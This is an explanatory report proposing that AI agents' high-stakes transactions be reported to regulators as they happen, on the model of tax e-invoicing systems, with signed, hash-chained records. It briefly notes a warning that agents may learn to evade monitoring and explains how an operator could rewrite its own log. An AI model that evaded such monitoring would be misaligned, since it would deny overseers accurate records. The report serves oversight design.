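# Reporting AI agents' transactions to regulators as they happen, on the model of tax e-invoicing

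## Tax invoices, AI agents and the idea of reporting transactions as they happen

Some countries require businesses to send each invoice to the tax authority when they issue it, and in several of these countries the invoice has no legal effect until the authority accepts it. These rules protect value-added tax (VAT), whose collection depends on invoices. AI systems have started to make payments, sign contracts and retrieve protected data with little or no human approval of each step. Regulators usually find out what such a system did some time later, from the firm that runs it. Copying the tax design could shorten that delay. The firm would send a regulator a signed record of each high-stakes transaction, either to get approval for it or to report it as it happens.

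### Why an invoice is worth money

VAT is a sales tax that the state collects at each stage of production. A business charges the tax on its sales, deducts the tax it paid on its purchases, and pays the state the difference. Suppose the rate is 20 per cent. Firm A sells timber to firm B for 100 and adds 20 of VAT, which A pays to the state. B makes a table and sells it to a consumer for 150 plus 30 of VAT. B deducts the 20 it paid to A and pays the state the remaining 10. The state receives 30 in all, and the consumer bears the full amount.

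B's deduction of 20 is its input credit, which it can usually claim only with a valid invoice from A. If A sells off the books, B loses the credit and owes the full 30, so B has a reason to insist on an invoice. B's claim then creates a record of A's sale. According to the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), this self-enforcement partly explains why more than 160 countries have adopted VAT, which on average brings in 30 per cent of their tax revenue. The incentive doesn't extend to consumers, who have no credit to claim and so no built-in reason to ask for a receipt.

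The 20 that B deducts also creates an opportunity for fraud. If B buys an invoice for timber that nobody delivered, it can deduct another 20 and claim a refund of 10 instead of paying 10. Alternatively, A can collect 20 of VAT from B and disappear without paying it to the state, while B, perhaps in good faith, still deducts it. In either case the state ends up with 10 instead of 30.

### From totals to single transactions

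For most of VAT's history, the tax authority saw very little of this. Waseem (2025) writes in *When Enforcement Goes Digital* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) advised countries adopting the tax to keep it simple and offered them a one-page model return. A firm entered its total sales, total purchases and the tax on each. Almost all countries used a form of this kind in the 1990s. An official could see from B's return that B had deducted 20, but would have had to check B's books to learn which supplier had charged it.

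Waseem counts more than 40 countries that now require firms to supply details of individual transactions, including Spain, Italy, Belgium, China, India, Brazil and Mexico. Some ask for a list of every sale and purchase with the periodic return, or for a regular extract from the firm's accounting system. Others make shops and restaurants use tills that transmit each sale. E-invoicing reaches furthest into ordinary trade between businesses. Firms issue invoices as structured data that a computer can read, and send them through a platform that the government designates.

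The authority can use that data for cross-matching, which means comparing the seller's and the buyer's records of the same transaction by computer. If B claims 20 on a purchase from A but A has reported no such sale, the mismatch shows up without an audit. Waseem points out that this catches a lie only when one party tells it without the other, because if A and B have agreed on a false invoice, their records match.

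Two kinds of system differ in timing. Under clearance, the authority must accept a record before the document or transaction is valid. A business using real-time reporting does not need the authority's approval, but the authority receives the record at once or soon after.

### AI agents as parties to transactions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making a payment or signing a contract, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the business or person who runs it and is responsible for what it does. The counterparty is the other party to the agent's transaction, such as a seller, a bank or another agent.

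A standing order, an older form of automatic payment, pays a fixed sum on a fixed day. With an AI agent, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the goal and the system works out the means, which it can change as new information comes in. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the IMF, gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some subject from any platform, at the best price, once it becomes available. The agent chooses when and where to look, though the note adds that a person typically still reviews and completes such a purchase.

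That last check can disappear. *RAILS* (2026), a paper on how to verify what agents do in commerce, describes a procurement agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part meets it and releases the payment. In another of its illustrations, a legal agent drafts a supply contract that gives away an indemnity, the other side's promise to cover certain losses, and nobody notices until after it is signed. Agents can also reach sensitive data. According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the payments company Stripe has built a connection that lets agents read payment data, create checkouts and manage subscriptions.

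Mills also reports that the Chinese payment platform Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in a single week of February 2026, on a service with 100 million users. The review cites no source for this figure, which covers only one platform, and does not break it down by value, so it is unclear how many of the payments were large enough to interest a regulator. Davidovic and Tourpe, writing two months later, still called the adoption of agents in payments early and limited. Even so, officials could not read the records themselves at a volume like Alipay's, which is a good reason to limit reporting to high-stakes transactions.

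### How a regulator learns what an agent did

Usually the operator keeps a log and shows it to the regulator on request. Reed and colleagues describe present oversight as mainly retrospective and reliant on information and analysis from the regulated firm. Logs can be very detailed, and the data stays with the firm until someone needs it. But Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft technical standard for records of agents' actions, objects that an operator can alter its own log and that no outside party vouches for it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, recommends logs that nobody can change afterwards, from which outside regulators could reconstruct events. This would prevent alteration, but the firm would still decide how much to record. Reed and colleagues see a perverse incentive for firms to monitor their agents loosely,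 because they can then plead ignorance instead of producing evidence for their own liability.

Firms may also report incidents to a regulator without being asked, but these reports come after the harm, and only if the firm recognises it as an incident. In a case Mills describes, a widely used model changes its behaviour after an update, and each firm that relies on it notices a marginal signal too weak to act on. No firm would recognise an incident, because the pattern is visible only across the market. Routine reports do not fill this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a system reaches the market, and that companies can generally meet their later duties to update those documents with periodic reports. Such a report may be accurate when it is written but not cover what the agent later does in use.

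The remaining option is for firms to send records to the regulator continuously, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The regulator then has its own copy, which the firm cannot quietly revise, and can compare firms with one another. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed related measures, including identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and examined their implications for privacy and the concentration of power. In that paper, the companies that deploy agents do the monitoring, much as social media companies filter posts. GovAI's summary of the paper suggests that regulators might want aggregated information about agents' activity. Continuous reporting would go further by giving the regulator each individual record.

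Understanding records is also much harder than receiving them. Reed and colleagues think that overseeing agents in operation is practical only if the regulator automates it, and they warn that training may give agents an incentive to evade monitoring.

### The proposal in its two forms

The basic unit of the proposal is the agent transaction record, a structured account of one agent transaction, intended for an authority. Each record has a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it since.

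Under clearance, the agent buying the $40,000 part picks the part and the supplier, and the operator's system sends the authority a record of the intended purchase. The payment goes out only after the authority's computers check the record and return an acceptance. Under real-time reporting, the agent pays first and the record follows within moments. The authority might then question the purchase or stop the agent from making another, but the agent has already spent the $40,000.

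The case for clearance is therefore strongest where an action is hard to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) takes a similar view of oversight inside a firm. For irreversible actions, it calls for intervention while the agent is acting, such as a confirmation step before anything with a high impact. If held actions pile up, however, organisations have a reason to narrow what they oversee, so the paper recommends suspending only the steps that depend on the held one and letting the agent continue with the rest. Davidovic and Tourpe raise a related worry about human approval of large payments, since delaying one payment can leave a firm short of cash for others. An automated check by an authority would presumably be quicker than a person, but every transaction it covered, from every operator, would have to wait for it.

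### Who has proposed it

As of December 2026, no regulator is known to run or pilot either form for AI agents. No regulator or author appears to have proposed the full invoice model, though several have proposed parts of it.

*The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, is the official text closest to this idea. It recommends that the FCA consider moving from periodic reporting towards "more continuous, event-driven data and intelligence flows". AI tools would monitor outcomes across firms in near real time, and human supervisors would decide what to do. The data would include complaints, prices and market trades. The review does not recommend recording each agent transaction or approving transactions in advance, and the FCA's board and executive will decide whether to adopt its recommendations. The FCA is also exploring whether agents could serve as a "first responder" in its own market monitoring,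 according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Mills notes that the UK has no registry of agent operators, so a firm that receives a payment request from an agent cannot tell it from an impostor's. Any reporting scheme would meet this obstacle early, because the regulator would first have to compile a list of operators like the list of registered businesses that a tax authority already has.

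Reed and colleagues come close to this idea in one sentence, which suggests that firms "or even directly" the regulator might monitor agents' actions. But they go on to ask for real-time access to logs, which leaves the records with the firm. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists possible rules for the payment system: compulsory registration of wallets that agents control, caps on value or volume, flags on unusual activity, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. A report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, recommends human approval or dual authorisation before payments above a threshold value, and an audit trail of every agent transaction, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring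 AI*. As the article describes them, these are controls for banks to apply to their own agents, without involving an authority.

Emirdag's draft supplies most of the technical side. The operator signs a record of each payment, trade, contract or access to regulated data and sends it to an independent custodian, who can add records but never delete or reorder them. Regulators are among those who can read the records later. If an authority were the custodian, the result would be very close to real-time reporting. But the draft is one author's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes internet standards, and this version lapsed on 15 October 2026.

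### What the analogy has to carry

Applying this model to AI agents is an analogy that nobody has yet tested, and the VAT example shows where it could fail. B asks A for an invoice because the invoice is worth 20 to B. An agent's counterparty gains nothing from having a transaction reported unless the law gives it a stake, for instance by making a contract unenforceable if the authority never received it.

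The other difficulty is that the record of an agent's transaction may not show the harm the agent did, whereas an invoice contains the figure the tax authority needs. *RAILS* describes an agent with valid authorisation that makes a valid payment to an honest merchant, who delivers what the agent ordered. The user still loses because the agent ordered the wrong thing. Cross-matching would not catch this, since both sides would report the transaction truthfully and their records would agree.

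Tax systems offer evidence on four questions about any scheme for reporting AI agents' transactions as they happen: whether reporting reduces fraud, what it costs businesses and authorities, how it affects privacy, and what happens to trade when the reporting system fails.

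## How a tax authority clears an invoice

Italy runs one of the largest clearance systems and publishes its rules in detail. Almost every invoice between parties in Italy must pass through a state platform called the Sistema di Interscambio ("exchange system", or SdI). The requirement has applied to sales to public bodies since 2014 and to sales to businesses and consumers since 1 January 2019. Italy was the first European country to make e-invoicing compulsory for all three kinds of buyer, according to the OECD's *Electronic Invoicing in Italy* (2021), a white paper from the Italian revenue agency, Agenzia delle Entrate. SdI handled 2.4 billion invoices in 2025, or about 6.6 million a day, according to the agency's summary of its year, *Recupero record nel 2025* (2026).

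Suppose A, the timber seller, and B, the table maker, are both Italian. Italy's standard VAT rate is 22 per cent, so A charges B 100 plus 22 in VAT. A sends the invoice to SdI, which passes it on to B if it meets the requirements.

### Preparing and sending the file

A's accounting software writes the invoice as an XML file, a text format that labels each piece of data. According to the Agenzia delle Entrate's guide for businesses (2025), the invoice must state the identities of A and B, its number and date, the nature, quality and quantity of the goods, the taxable amount, the VAT rate and the amount of VAT. The file also needs a delivery address for B, usually a seven-character code or an address for certified email, an Italian service that proves who sent a message and when it arrived. A firm without suitable software can use the agency's free programs. One of these is a web form that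 looks up B's tax number in the national register as A fills it in, and A cannot continue if the number does not exist.

A does not have to sign the file if the invoice is to a business or consumer, but SdI checks any signature it finds. SdI identifies the sender by the route the file takes. A can log in to the agency's portal with a national digital identity, attach the file to a certified email, or connect its own servers to SdI. To connect directly, A signs an agreement, passes a series of tests and receives a digital certificate for its system, according to the Agenzia delle Entrate's technical specifications.

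A can also have an accountant or a software provider send the invoice, so the mailbox or connection that SdI recognises may belong to someone else. The file's name includes an identifier for the sender, but SdI does not check it against the data in the invoice. As a partial safeguard, A can register the channels it normally uses and get a warning when an invoice in its name arrives through another. This gap would weaken a scheme for AI agents, because a regulator would want to know which operator vouches for a record as well as which connection delivered it. Emirdag's draft standard deals with this by having the operator sign each record.

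When the file arrives, A gets an acknowledgement, which confirms only that SdI has received it. Legally, A has not yet issued an invoice. Some routes involve a delay, since SdI usually collects files from large senders' servers every ten minutes.

### What the automatic checks cover

SdI gives the file an identification number and checks it. Every compulsory field must be filled in, the tax numbers of A and B must exist in the national register, and the file must contain a delivery address. The figures must also agree, so a charge of 100 taxed at 22 per cent must show VAT of 22. SdI rejects a file that A has already sent.

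The agency can add checks over time. Sistema Ratio (2026), an Italian information service for accountants, reports that since 15 May 2026 SdI has rejected an invoice at once if A leaves out the VAT number of a buyer in a VAT group. A VAT group is a set of companies that the tax authority treats as one taxpayer. The new specifications gave accountants and software makers about six weeks' notice of the change.

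The agency says it checks invoices to reduce processing errors and to keep faulty invoices from reaching buyers, where they could cause disputes and delay payment. Neither reason concerns fraud. The white paper describes the checks as formal controls, so A's invoice passes even if A has no timber.

Checking and delivery take between a few minutes and five days, and take longest when SdI has a very large number of invoices to process. Five days is also the legal limit for telling A about a rejection, under Agenzia delle Entrate's *Regole tecniche per l'emissione e la ricezione delle fatture elettroniche*. The agency gives only this range, so it is unclear how often an invoice takes more than a few minutes.

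SdI now rejects only a small share of files. The rate was 2.48 per cent in 2019 and 1.60 per cent in 2020, according to the white paper, but at more than two billion files a year, even the lower rate means over 30 million rejections. When e-invoicing covered only sales to public bodies, SdI rejected 22 per cent of files in September 2014 and about 19 per cent in October, according to Confindustria (2014), the Italian employers' federation. The most common causes were badly named files and mistakes in the public body's tax identifier. By early 2016 the rate had fallen to around 6 per cent, according to AgID (2016), the government's digital agency.

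A scheme for agents could have a similar start. Operators' software might make fewer mistakes than suppliers preparing their first e-invoices, but even a rejection rate of a few per cent would matter if every rejection held up a payment.

### Rejection, acceptance and the buyer's credit

If the file fails a check, SdI does not forward it to B. Instead, it sends A a rejection receipt with an error code and a short explanation, and the invoice counts as not issued. If the file contains several invoices, none of them count as issued. A corrects the mistake and sends the invoice again, preferably with the same number and date.

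If the file passes, SdI delivers it to B and sends A a delivery receipt. The receipt contains SdI's identification number, the delivery date and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file that stops matching if anyone alters the file. SdI signs its receipts electronically, so A can prove what the system accepted.

If SdI cannot deliver an accepted invoice, for instance because B's mailbox is full, it places the invoice in B's private area of the agency's website and notifies A, who must tell B by some other means that it is there. The invoice counts as issued at this point, but B can deduct the VAT only from the day B views it.

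If A bypasses SdI by sending B a PDF or the XML file directly, the invoice counts as never issued. A faces a penalty and B loses its input credit of 22, so B has good reason to withhold payment until an invoice arrives through SdI. If A never sends a proper invoice, B may also submit its own version to SdI, naming A as the supplier and including a code to show that it came from the buyer.

SdI can stop an invoice from having legal effect, but it cannot stop the sale, the delivery of the timber or B's payment. A may have delivered the timber weeks before sending the invoice, because a seller who provides a delivery note with the goods has until the 15th of the following month to send it. A regulator that held back an AI agent's payment until acceptance would be applying a stricter rule than Italy's, and it would need to answer in much less than five days.

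### Storage and comparison with tax returns

A and B must both archive the invoice in a way that keeps it readable and unaltered. They can pay a certified provider or use the agency's free service, which, according to the white paper, stores invoices for 15 years.

The agency also uses the invoices that a business has issued and received to draft the business's VAT registers, periodic VAT calculations and annual return. The business can start from these drafts instead of compiling the figures again. The agency can also compare the invoices with the tax that the business declares and pays. If A leaves the 22 out of its return, the agency can detect the omission from the invoice it already holds.

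At this stage the agency is checking for wrongdoing, whereas SdI's first checks are for mistakes. But A has already issued the invoice, and B may already have used it to claim a credit. According to the white paper, the gain is that the agency can detect fraud or missing VAT payments before the business files its return.

### Clearance in Brazil, India and Poland

Brazil's system, the Nota Fiscal Eletrônica (NF-e), is older than Italy's. Waseem dates the obligation to 2006 and says the supplier digitally signs an XML invoice, sends it to a state tax authority for real-time validation, and keeps it for at least five years. Brazil requires the signature that Italy leaves optional, which ties the invoice to the supplier as well as to the connection used to send it. Brazil also has separate electronic documents for services, transport and communications, and has been working to unify them.

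The Brazilian authorities have more power to stop a transaction than the Italian agency does. The supplier needs authorisation before the goods leave, and a printed summary with the invoice's access key travels with them. An inspector on the road can check whether a shipment has an authorised invoice and hold it if it does not. The inspector can also open the lorry and discover missing timber, which a check on the file could not reveal.

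In India, a firm with turnover above a set threshold submits its invoice to a central Invoice Registration Portal. The portal validates the data and returns a unique reference number and a QR code, which the seller includes on the invoice. If a firm covered by the rule does not register an invoice, the invoice is not valid. India first applied the rule in October 2020 to firms with turnover above 5 billion rupees, and had lowered the threshold to 50 million by August 2023.

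Waseem counts the Indian system as clearance, but it does not always work in real time. Since April 2025, firms with a turnover above 100 million rupees have had 30 days from the date of an invoice to upload it, so the authority may learn of a sale a month after it happens. The portal can refuse to register a late invoice, and the buyer then has trouble claiming the tax credit. A scheme for agents would therefore have to decide separately whether a transaction needs the authority's approval and how quickly the authority must hear of it.

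Poland's national e-invoice system, the Krajowy System e-Faktur (KSeF), is the newest. Firms with sales above 200 million zloty in 2024 had to start using it on 1 February 2026, and most others on 1 April. An audit of KSeF had recommended the staggered start as a condition for technical stability, according to the explanatory notes to the bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament.

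Firms issued 78,343,493 invoices in KSeF between 1 February and 23 March, according to the finance ministry's reply to a member of parliament, *Interpelacja nr 15784* (Ministerstwo Finansów, 2026). That is about 1.5 million a day, before most firms had to take part. Another reply (Ministerstwo Finansów, 2026) breaks down the first stage's invoices by type of issuer. Some 39,000 companies and other organisations had issued 39.2 million invoices, about 1,000 each, while 152,000 individuals had issued 1.5 million, about ten each. A fifth of the issuers thus accounted for 96 per cent of the invoices. If agents' transactions were similarly concentrated, a regulator could cover most of them by starting with a small number of operators.

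KSeF identifies senders mainly by login, as Italy does, and gives each accepted invoice a number. A Polish business cannot object to receiving its invoices only through KSeF, according to a ministry reply that the Sejm published. Nobody can delete an invoice from the system, even if the named buyer bought nothing. The Ministerstwo Finansów says the seller must instead issue a correction that reduces the invoice to zero, and the buyer can report a suspected scam. It adds that receiving such an invoice does not in itself harm the buyer legally. If KSeF fails, firms can issue invoices offline and submit them later.

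From 1 January 2027, Poland will require a business that pays another by bank transfer to quote the invoice's KSeF number, or a collective number if it is paying several invoices at once. The rule does not make banks refuse transfers without a number, so the authority still cannot stop a payment. But it could match payments to invoices, which SdI's checks do not do. The same link would be useful for agents, since an authority could look for payments that have no record.

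Poland is also more lenient with firms at the start than Italy was. It imposes no penalties for mistakes in using KSeF during 2026, and it has cut the wait for VAT refunds from 60 days to 40.

### Reporting without approval in Hungary and Spain

In Hungary, a seller can issue an invoice without anyone's permission. A's software creates the invoice, A sends it to B, and the software automatically sends the data to the tax authority at once. The authority's server returns a confirmation or an error message. If there is an error, A has to correct the report and may face a fine, but B already has a valid invoice and can deduct the VAT. Hungary introduced this system in July 2018 for larger invoices between businesses, and since 2021 it has covered almost all sales, including those to consumers.

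Spain allows more time. Its Suministro Inmediato de Información ("immediate supply of information") has applied since 2017 to businesses with turnover above €6 million, VAT groups and companies that claim monthly refunds. They send the tax authority the details of invoices they have issued and received, generally within four days, not counting weekends and holidays. Waseem lists the system among e-invoicing schemes, but the invoice can still be on paper. When the seller and the buyer both report, the authority can compare their records within days instead of waiting for their tax returns.

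Neither Spain's nor Hungary's tax authority can stop a sale or an invoice, but each can see the transaction soon afterwards and then question it, start an audit or hold back a refund. In return, firms can still issue invoices when the authority's system breaks down, though the authority receives the information late. The reporting deadline would matter more for AI agents than for most traders, because an agent that makes hundreds of purchases an hour could repeat a mistake thousands of times within the four days Spain allows. Under Hungary's immediate transmission, a regulator could notice the mistake on the first day if its computers were checking for it.

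The European Commission describes Italy's system as real-time reporting because the data reaches the agency almost at once. But the Commission also says that SdI checks invoices before they are accepted, so this report treats the system as clearance.

### Private platforms in France

In France, businesses exchange invoices through private companies' platforms. The seller and the buyer each choose a platform approved by the tax administration. The seller's platform checks the invoice's format and sends it to the buyer's platform, using a state directory to find the address. It also extracts the data the tax administration needs and sends it through a public portal. For sales to consumers and many cross-border sales, businesses only report data and don't exchange e-invoices through the platforms. Under French law, all businesses must be able to receive e-invoices from 1 September 2026, and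 large and mid-sized ones must issue them from the same date. Smaller firms must issue them from September 2027.

In France, the platforms that can reject faulty invoices are run by private companies. The tax administration cannot approve or refuse individual invoices in advance, but it can withdraw a platform's approval. It also learns of some events that the first checks by Italy's SdI do not capture, because platforms report whether the buyer has refused an invoice and, for many services, whether the seller has received payment.

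This model may suit AI agents better than a single state platform would. Banks, payment companies and marketplaces already handle agents' transactions, and a regulator could approve some of them to check records and forward the data it needs. The regulator would then depend on companies that are checking their own customers, the agents' operators. France's system is too new to show how well supervising the platforms deals with this conflict of interest.

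### The EU timetable

Until recently, the EU's VAT Directive hindered compulsory e-invoicing by requiring member states to accept paper invoices and making electronic ones subject to the buyer's consent. Italy could introduce its system only with special permission, which it had to renew. The existing permission was due to expire on 31 December 2024, according to the European Commission's proposal for the latest renewal (2024). The extension was to last until the end of 2025 or until a new directive allowed such systems, whichever came first, according to Bloomberg Tax's *European Commission Adopts Proposal for Council Decision on Italy's Request* (2024).

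The EU adopted the new directive in March 2025 as part of a package called VAT in the Digital Age. Since 14 April 2025, member states have been able to require e-invoicing for domestic sales without asking for permission. From 1 July 2030, businesses that sell to businesses in other member states must issue e-invoices, generally within ten days of the sale, and report the data to their tax authority at the same time. Buyers must report the purchase within five days of receiving the invoice. Countries that already had domestic real-time systems, such as Italy, have until 2035 to bring them into line with the EU standard.

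The EU has therefore chosen to have both parties report cross-border sales. The two tax authorities can compare the seller's record with the buyer's, but the seller does not wait for either authority to approve the transaction. AI agents that trade across borders would raise the same problem of competing authorities. The EU needed a common invoice standard and more than five years of preparation to address that problem for VAT.

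The table follows A's invoice through the Italian system.

| Step | What goes in | What the system checks | What comes out | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Details of A and B, goods, price, VAT and delivery address | B's tax number, if A uses the agency's web form | An XML file | Whether the sale took place |
| Identification of the sender | A portal login, certified email or direct connection; a signature is optional | The channel, and the signature if there is one | A link between the file and a channel | Whether the sender's identifier in the file name fits the invoice |
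| Transmission | The XML file, alone or with others | Whether the file arrived | An acknowledgement, which does not make the invoice valid | The contents of the invoice |
| Automatic checks | The file and the national tax register | Compulsory fields, tax numbers, VAT arithmetic and duplicates | Acceptance, or rejection with an error code | Whether the goods exist and the price is genuine |
| Delivery | The accepted invoice and B's address | Whether B's channel is working | Delivery to B, or a copy in B's area of the agency's website; a receipt for A | Whether B agrees with the invoice |
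| Storage | The invoice and its hash | Whether the file has changed | An archived copy for A and B | Whether the original was true |
| Comparison with tax returns | Stored invoices, returns and VAT payments | Whether the amounts agree | Draft returns and discrepancies to investigate | Sales without an invoice, and false invoices that A and B both support |

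## What a signed record of an agent's transaction would contain

Italy's SdI can check invoices by computer because the rules fix which fields an invoice must contain and the file labels each one. To check AI agents' transactions the same way, a regulator would need a similar list of required fields. No authority is known to have drawn one up, but several drafts and prototypes published in 2026 define most of the fields.

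### The record of a $40,000 purchase

Suppose a pump fails in a factory. The factory's purchasing agent reads the specification, compares offers and buys a replacement from a supplier for $40,000.

The record would have to identify the operator, which is the manufacturer. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), a draft technical standard that ties such records to EU and US law, requires an identifier for a legal entity, not a person. It recommends the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations.

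The agent needs its own identifier too, since one operator may run hundreds of agents. In Emirdag's draft standard, this identifier stays the same when the operator updates the model, and a separate field lists the model, its version and the software around it. A regulator could use the version field to trace a faulty model update, like the one Mills describes, by looking across firms for problems that began with the same version.

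The record must also show, through a mandate, that the agent had authority to spend the money. The finance director might sign a mandate that lets the agent buy spare parts from approved suppliers until 31 December, for up to $50,000 a purchase and $200,000 in total, with a person's approval required for any purchase above $25,000. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a format that can express all these limits, for a system that blocks any action outside a mandate. Each permission names a tool the agent may use, restricts the inputs and can cap the total. It also states whether the agent may act alone, must wait for a person or may not act at all. Emirdag makes proof of the mandate optional, but the body that receives the records may demand it for some kinds of action, and would presumably do so for a $40,000 payment.

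The purpose of a transaction is harder to record in a single field. Racioppi's mandates include a declared purpose, which the software copies into every record. For the pump, the purpose might be "replace the failed pump on line 3". A computer can do little with such a phrase, so references to other documents would be more useful. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind the LEI, outlines a pilot in which the agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and confirms delivery before it prepares a payment. If the record cited the purchase order, an authority could check whether the agent bought the pump the factory ordered.

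In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) deliberately leave the agent's reasoning out of their prototype's records. They point out that reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that model suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Emirdag allows the operator to include a hash of the reasoning in the record, so that an investigator who later obtains the reasoning can check that it is the original.

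The counterparty, the goods, the amount and the time are the fields most like those on an invoice. Emirdag's format has no dedicated field for the counterparty or the amount, which could appear only in a written summary or in a reference to another system. An authority would have to add both fields, because cross-matching depends on them. For time, the draft distinguishes when the action finished from when the operator's software captured it, and requires the operator to submit the record within 300 seconds of capture.

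Three further fields cover the policy check, human approval and the outcome. The policy check is the operator's automatic test of the purchase against the mandate and the operator's internal rules. Gomes Marques requires a hash of the rules in force, and requires an operator that tested nothing to label the record an observation instead of an approval. For human approval, Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved the action, when, and what the approver saw on the screen. They recommend that the approver sign, because anyone can type a name into a log. The outcome field in Emirdag's format shows whether the action succeeded, failed, succeeded in part, was reversed or still awaits confirmation.

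| Field | Entry for the pump | Equivalent on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Second record in the agent's series; 3 December 2026, 14:05:22 | Invoice number and date |
| Operator | The manufacturer's LEI | Buyer's name and tax number |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 7 | None |
| Model and software | Name and version of the model and its tools | None |
| Mandate | Signed by the finance director; up to $50,000 a purchase; expires 31 December | None |
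| Purpose | Replace the failed pump; purchase order 1182 | None, though some invoices quote an order number |
| Counterparty | The supplier's LEI or tax number | Seller's name and tax number |
| Action | Buy and pay for one pump | Nature and quantity of the goods |
| Amount | $40,000 | Taxable amount, VAT rate and VAT |
| Policy check | Within the mandate; needs a person's approval | None |
| Human approval | Signed by the maintenance manager at 14:03 | None |
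| Outcome | Payment completed, with the bank's reference | None |
| Signature | The operator's | Optional in Italy, compulsory in Brazil |

An invoice doesn't need to record authority and purpose because the VAT on a sale is the same whoever ordered the goods. With an agent, the figures can all be correct even if nobody authorised the purchase or the agent bought the wrong pump. These two fields therefore partly address the problem that a truthful record may not reveal the harm. They help only if the mandate and the order are specific, since almost any purchase would satisfy a mandate to "buy what the factory needs".

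Under clearance, the authority would receive the record before the payment, so the record could not include the outcome. The operator would have to send a second record after the payment and link the two. Emirdag's format suits real-time reporting better, since its main timestamp records when the action finished.

### How signatures and hashes protect the record

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The manufacturer keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software combines the secret key with the record to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches both the record and the key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

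The other basic tool is the hash, which SdI also includes in its receipts. Most of these designs compute it with the SHA-256 function, which gives 64 characters for a file of any length and makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash.

Any difference in how a record is written changes its hash, so everyone must write it in exactly the same way. For example, "40000" and "40000.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. Common programming libraries write the same decimal number differently, so Gomes Marques bans the usual computer format for decimal numbers from the data to be hashed. An amount with cents must instead be stored as text or as a pair of whole numbers.

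Signatures protect single records, but an operator could still remove one from the series. A hash chain makes this harder by including a code from each record in the next. In Emirdag's draft, each record's link is

link = SHA-256(hash of the record ‖ previous link ‖ time ‖ agent's identifier),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The first record uses zeros in place of a previous link. Suppose the agent bought some seals before the pump and some lubricant after it. With invented links of four characters, the chain would look like this:

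| Record | Purchase | Previous link | Own link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seals, $1,200 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pump, $40,000 | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Lubricant, $900 | b204 | e95a |

If someone changes the pump's price to $4,000, the hash of record 2 changes, so its link and signature no longer match. A person with the secret key could sign the altered record again and compute a new link, say 31d9, but record 3 would still contain b204, and the mismatch would reveal the change. Deleting record 2 would also be detectable, because the numbers would jump from 1 to 3 and record 3 would refer to b204 when the link before it is now 7c1e.

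A forger with the key could alter record 2 and also recompute record 3. The new chain would be consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final link, e95a, could detect the change. Deleting record 3, the latest, would also leave no trace in the other two. A chain that only the operator holds therefore gives little protection against the operator. Under real-time reporting, the authority would hold each link from the moment it arrived, so the operator could not rewrite the chain unnoticed.

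A Merkle tree lets an operator prove that a record belongs to a large batch without supplying the other records. For a batch of four records with hashes h1 to h4, the software hashes h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, then hashes the two results together to get a single code, the root. To prove that record 2 belongs to the batch, the operator supplies the record, h1 and the combined hash of h3 and h4. The authority computes h2, works up to the root and checks that it matches the root it already holds. The list of supplied hashes, called an inclusion proof, stays short even for a batch of a million records, which needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

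Bindschaedler and colleagues also chain the roots, so that a missing batch can be detected in the same way as a missing record. An operator could send an authority only the roots and produce individual records on request. This would require sending very little data, but the authority could not inspect or cross-match a purchase until it asked for the record.

A timestamp from an outside service proves that a record or root existed by a certain time, although the purchase may have happened earlier. The service signs the hash together with the time and does not need to see the record. According to Racioppi, a timestamp from a qualified provider gives the log a legal presumption of integrity under EU law. The operator can still rewrite anything recorded since the last timestamp, so longer intervals between timestamps leave more room for tampering.

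Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. On the network they tested, publishing one root for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think this is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed in advance whom to trust. An operator that reports to an authority does not have that problem, so the authority's signed receipt would be enough.

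The techniques are well established, but ordinary logging products for agents do not use them. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper on a system for recording what agents do, surveyed the documentation of eleven such products in June 2026 and found that none offered cryptographic protection against later changes to stored logs.

### Record formats still in draft

Internet-Drafts are working documents that lapse after six months unless renewed. Three from 2026 define records of agents' actions, and each is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. Emirdag's draft lapsed in October. The April version of Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) lapsed the same month. It sets out a general format for recording whether software allowed or refused an agent's request. Gomes Marques's draft, which runs until 21 January 2027, builds on Farley's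 format and makes several optional parts compulsory, including the link to the previous record, the hash of the rules and an outside timestamp.

Farley's format covers refusals as well as completed actions. If the purchasing agent tried five times to buy a $90,000 pump and the software stopped it each time, a regulator would learn of the attempts, which no invoice would show. Farley also defines a spending receipt that gives the amount, the currency and the decision but deliberately omits the organisation, the agent and the chain of authority. A shop could use this receipt to confirm that a purchase was within budget without learning whose budget it was, but a regulator would need the omitted details.

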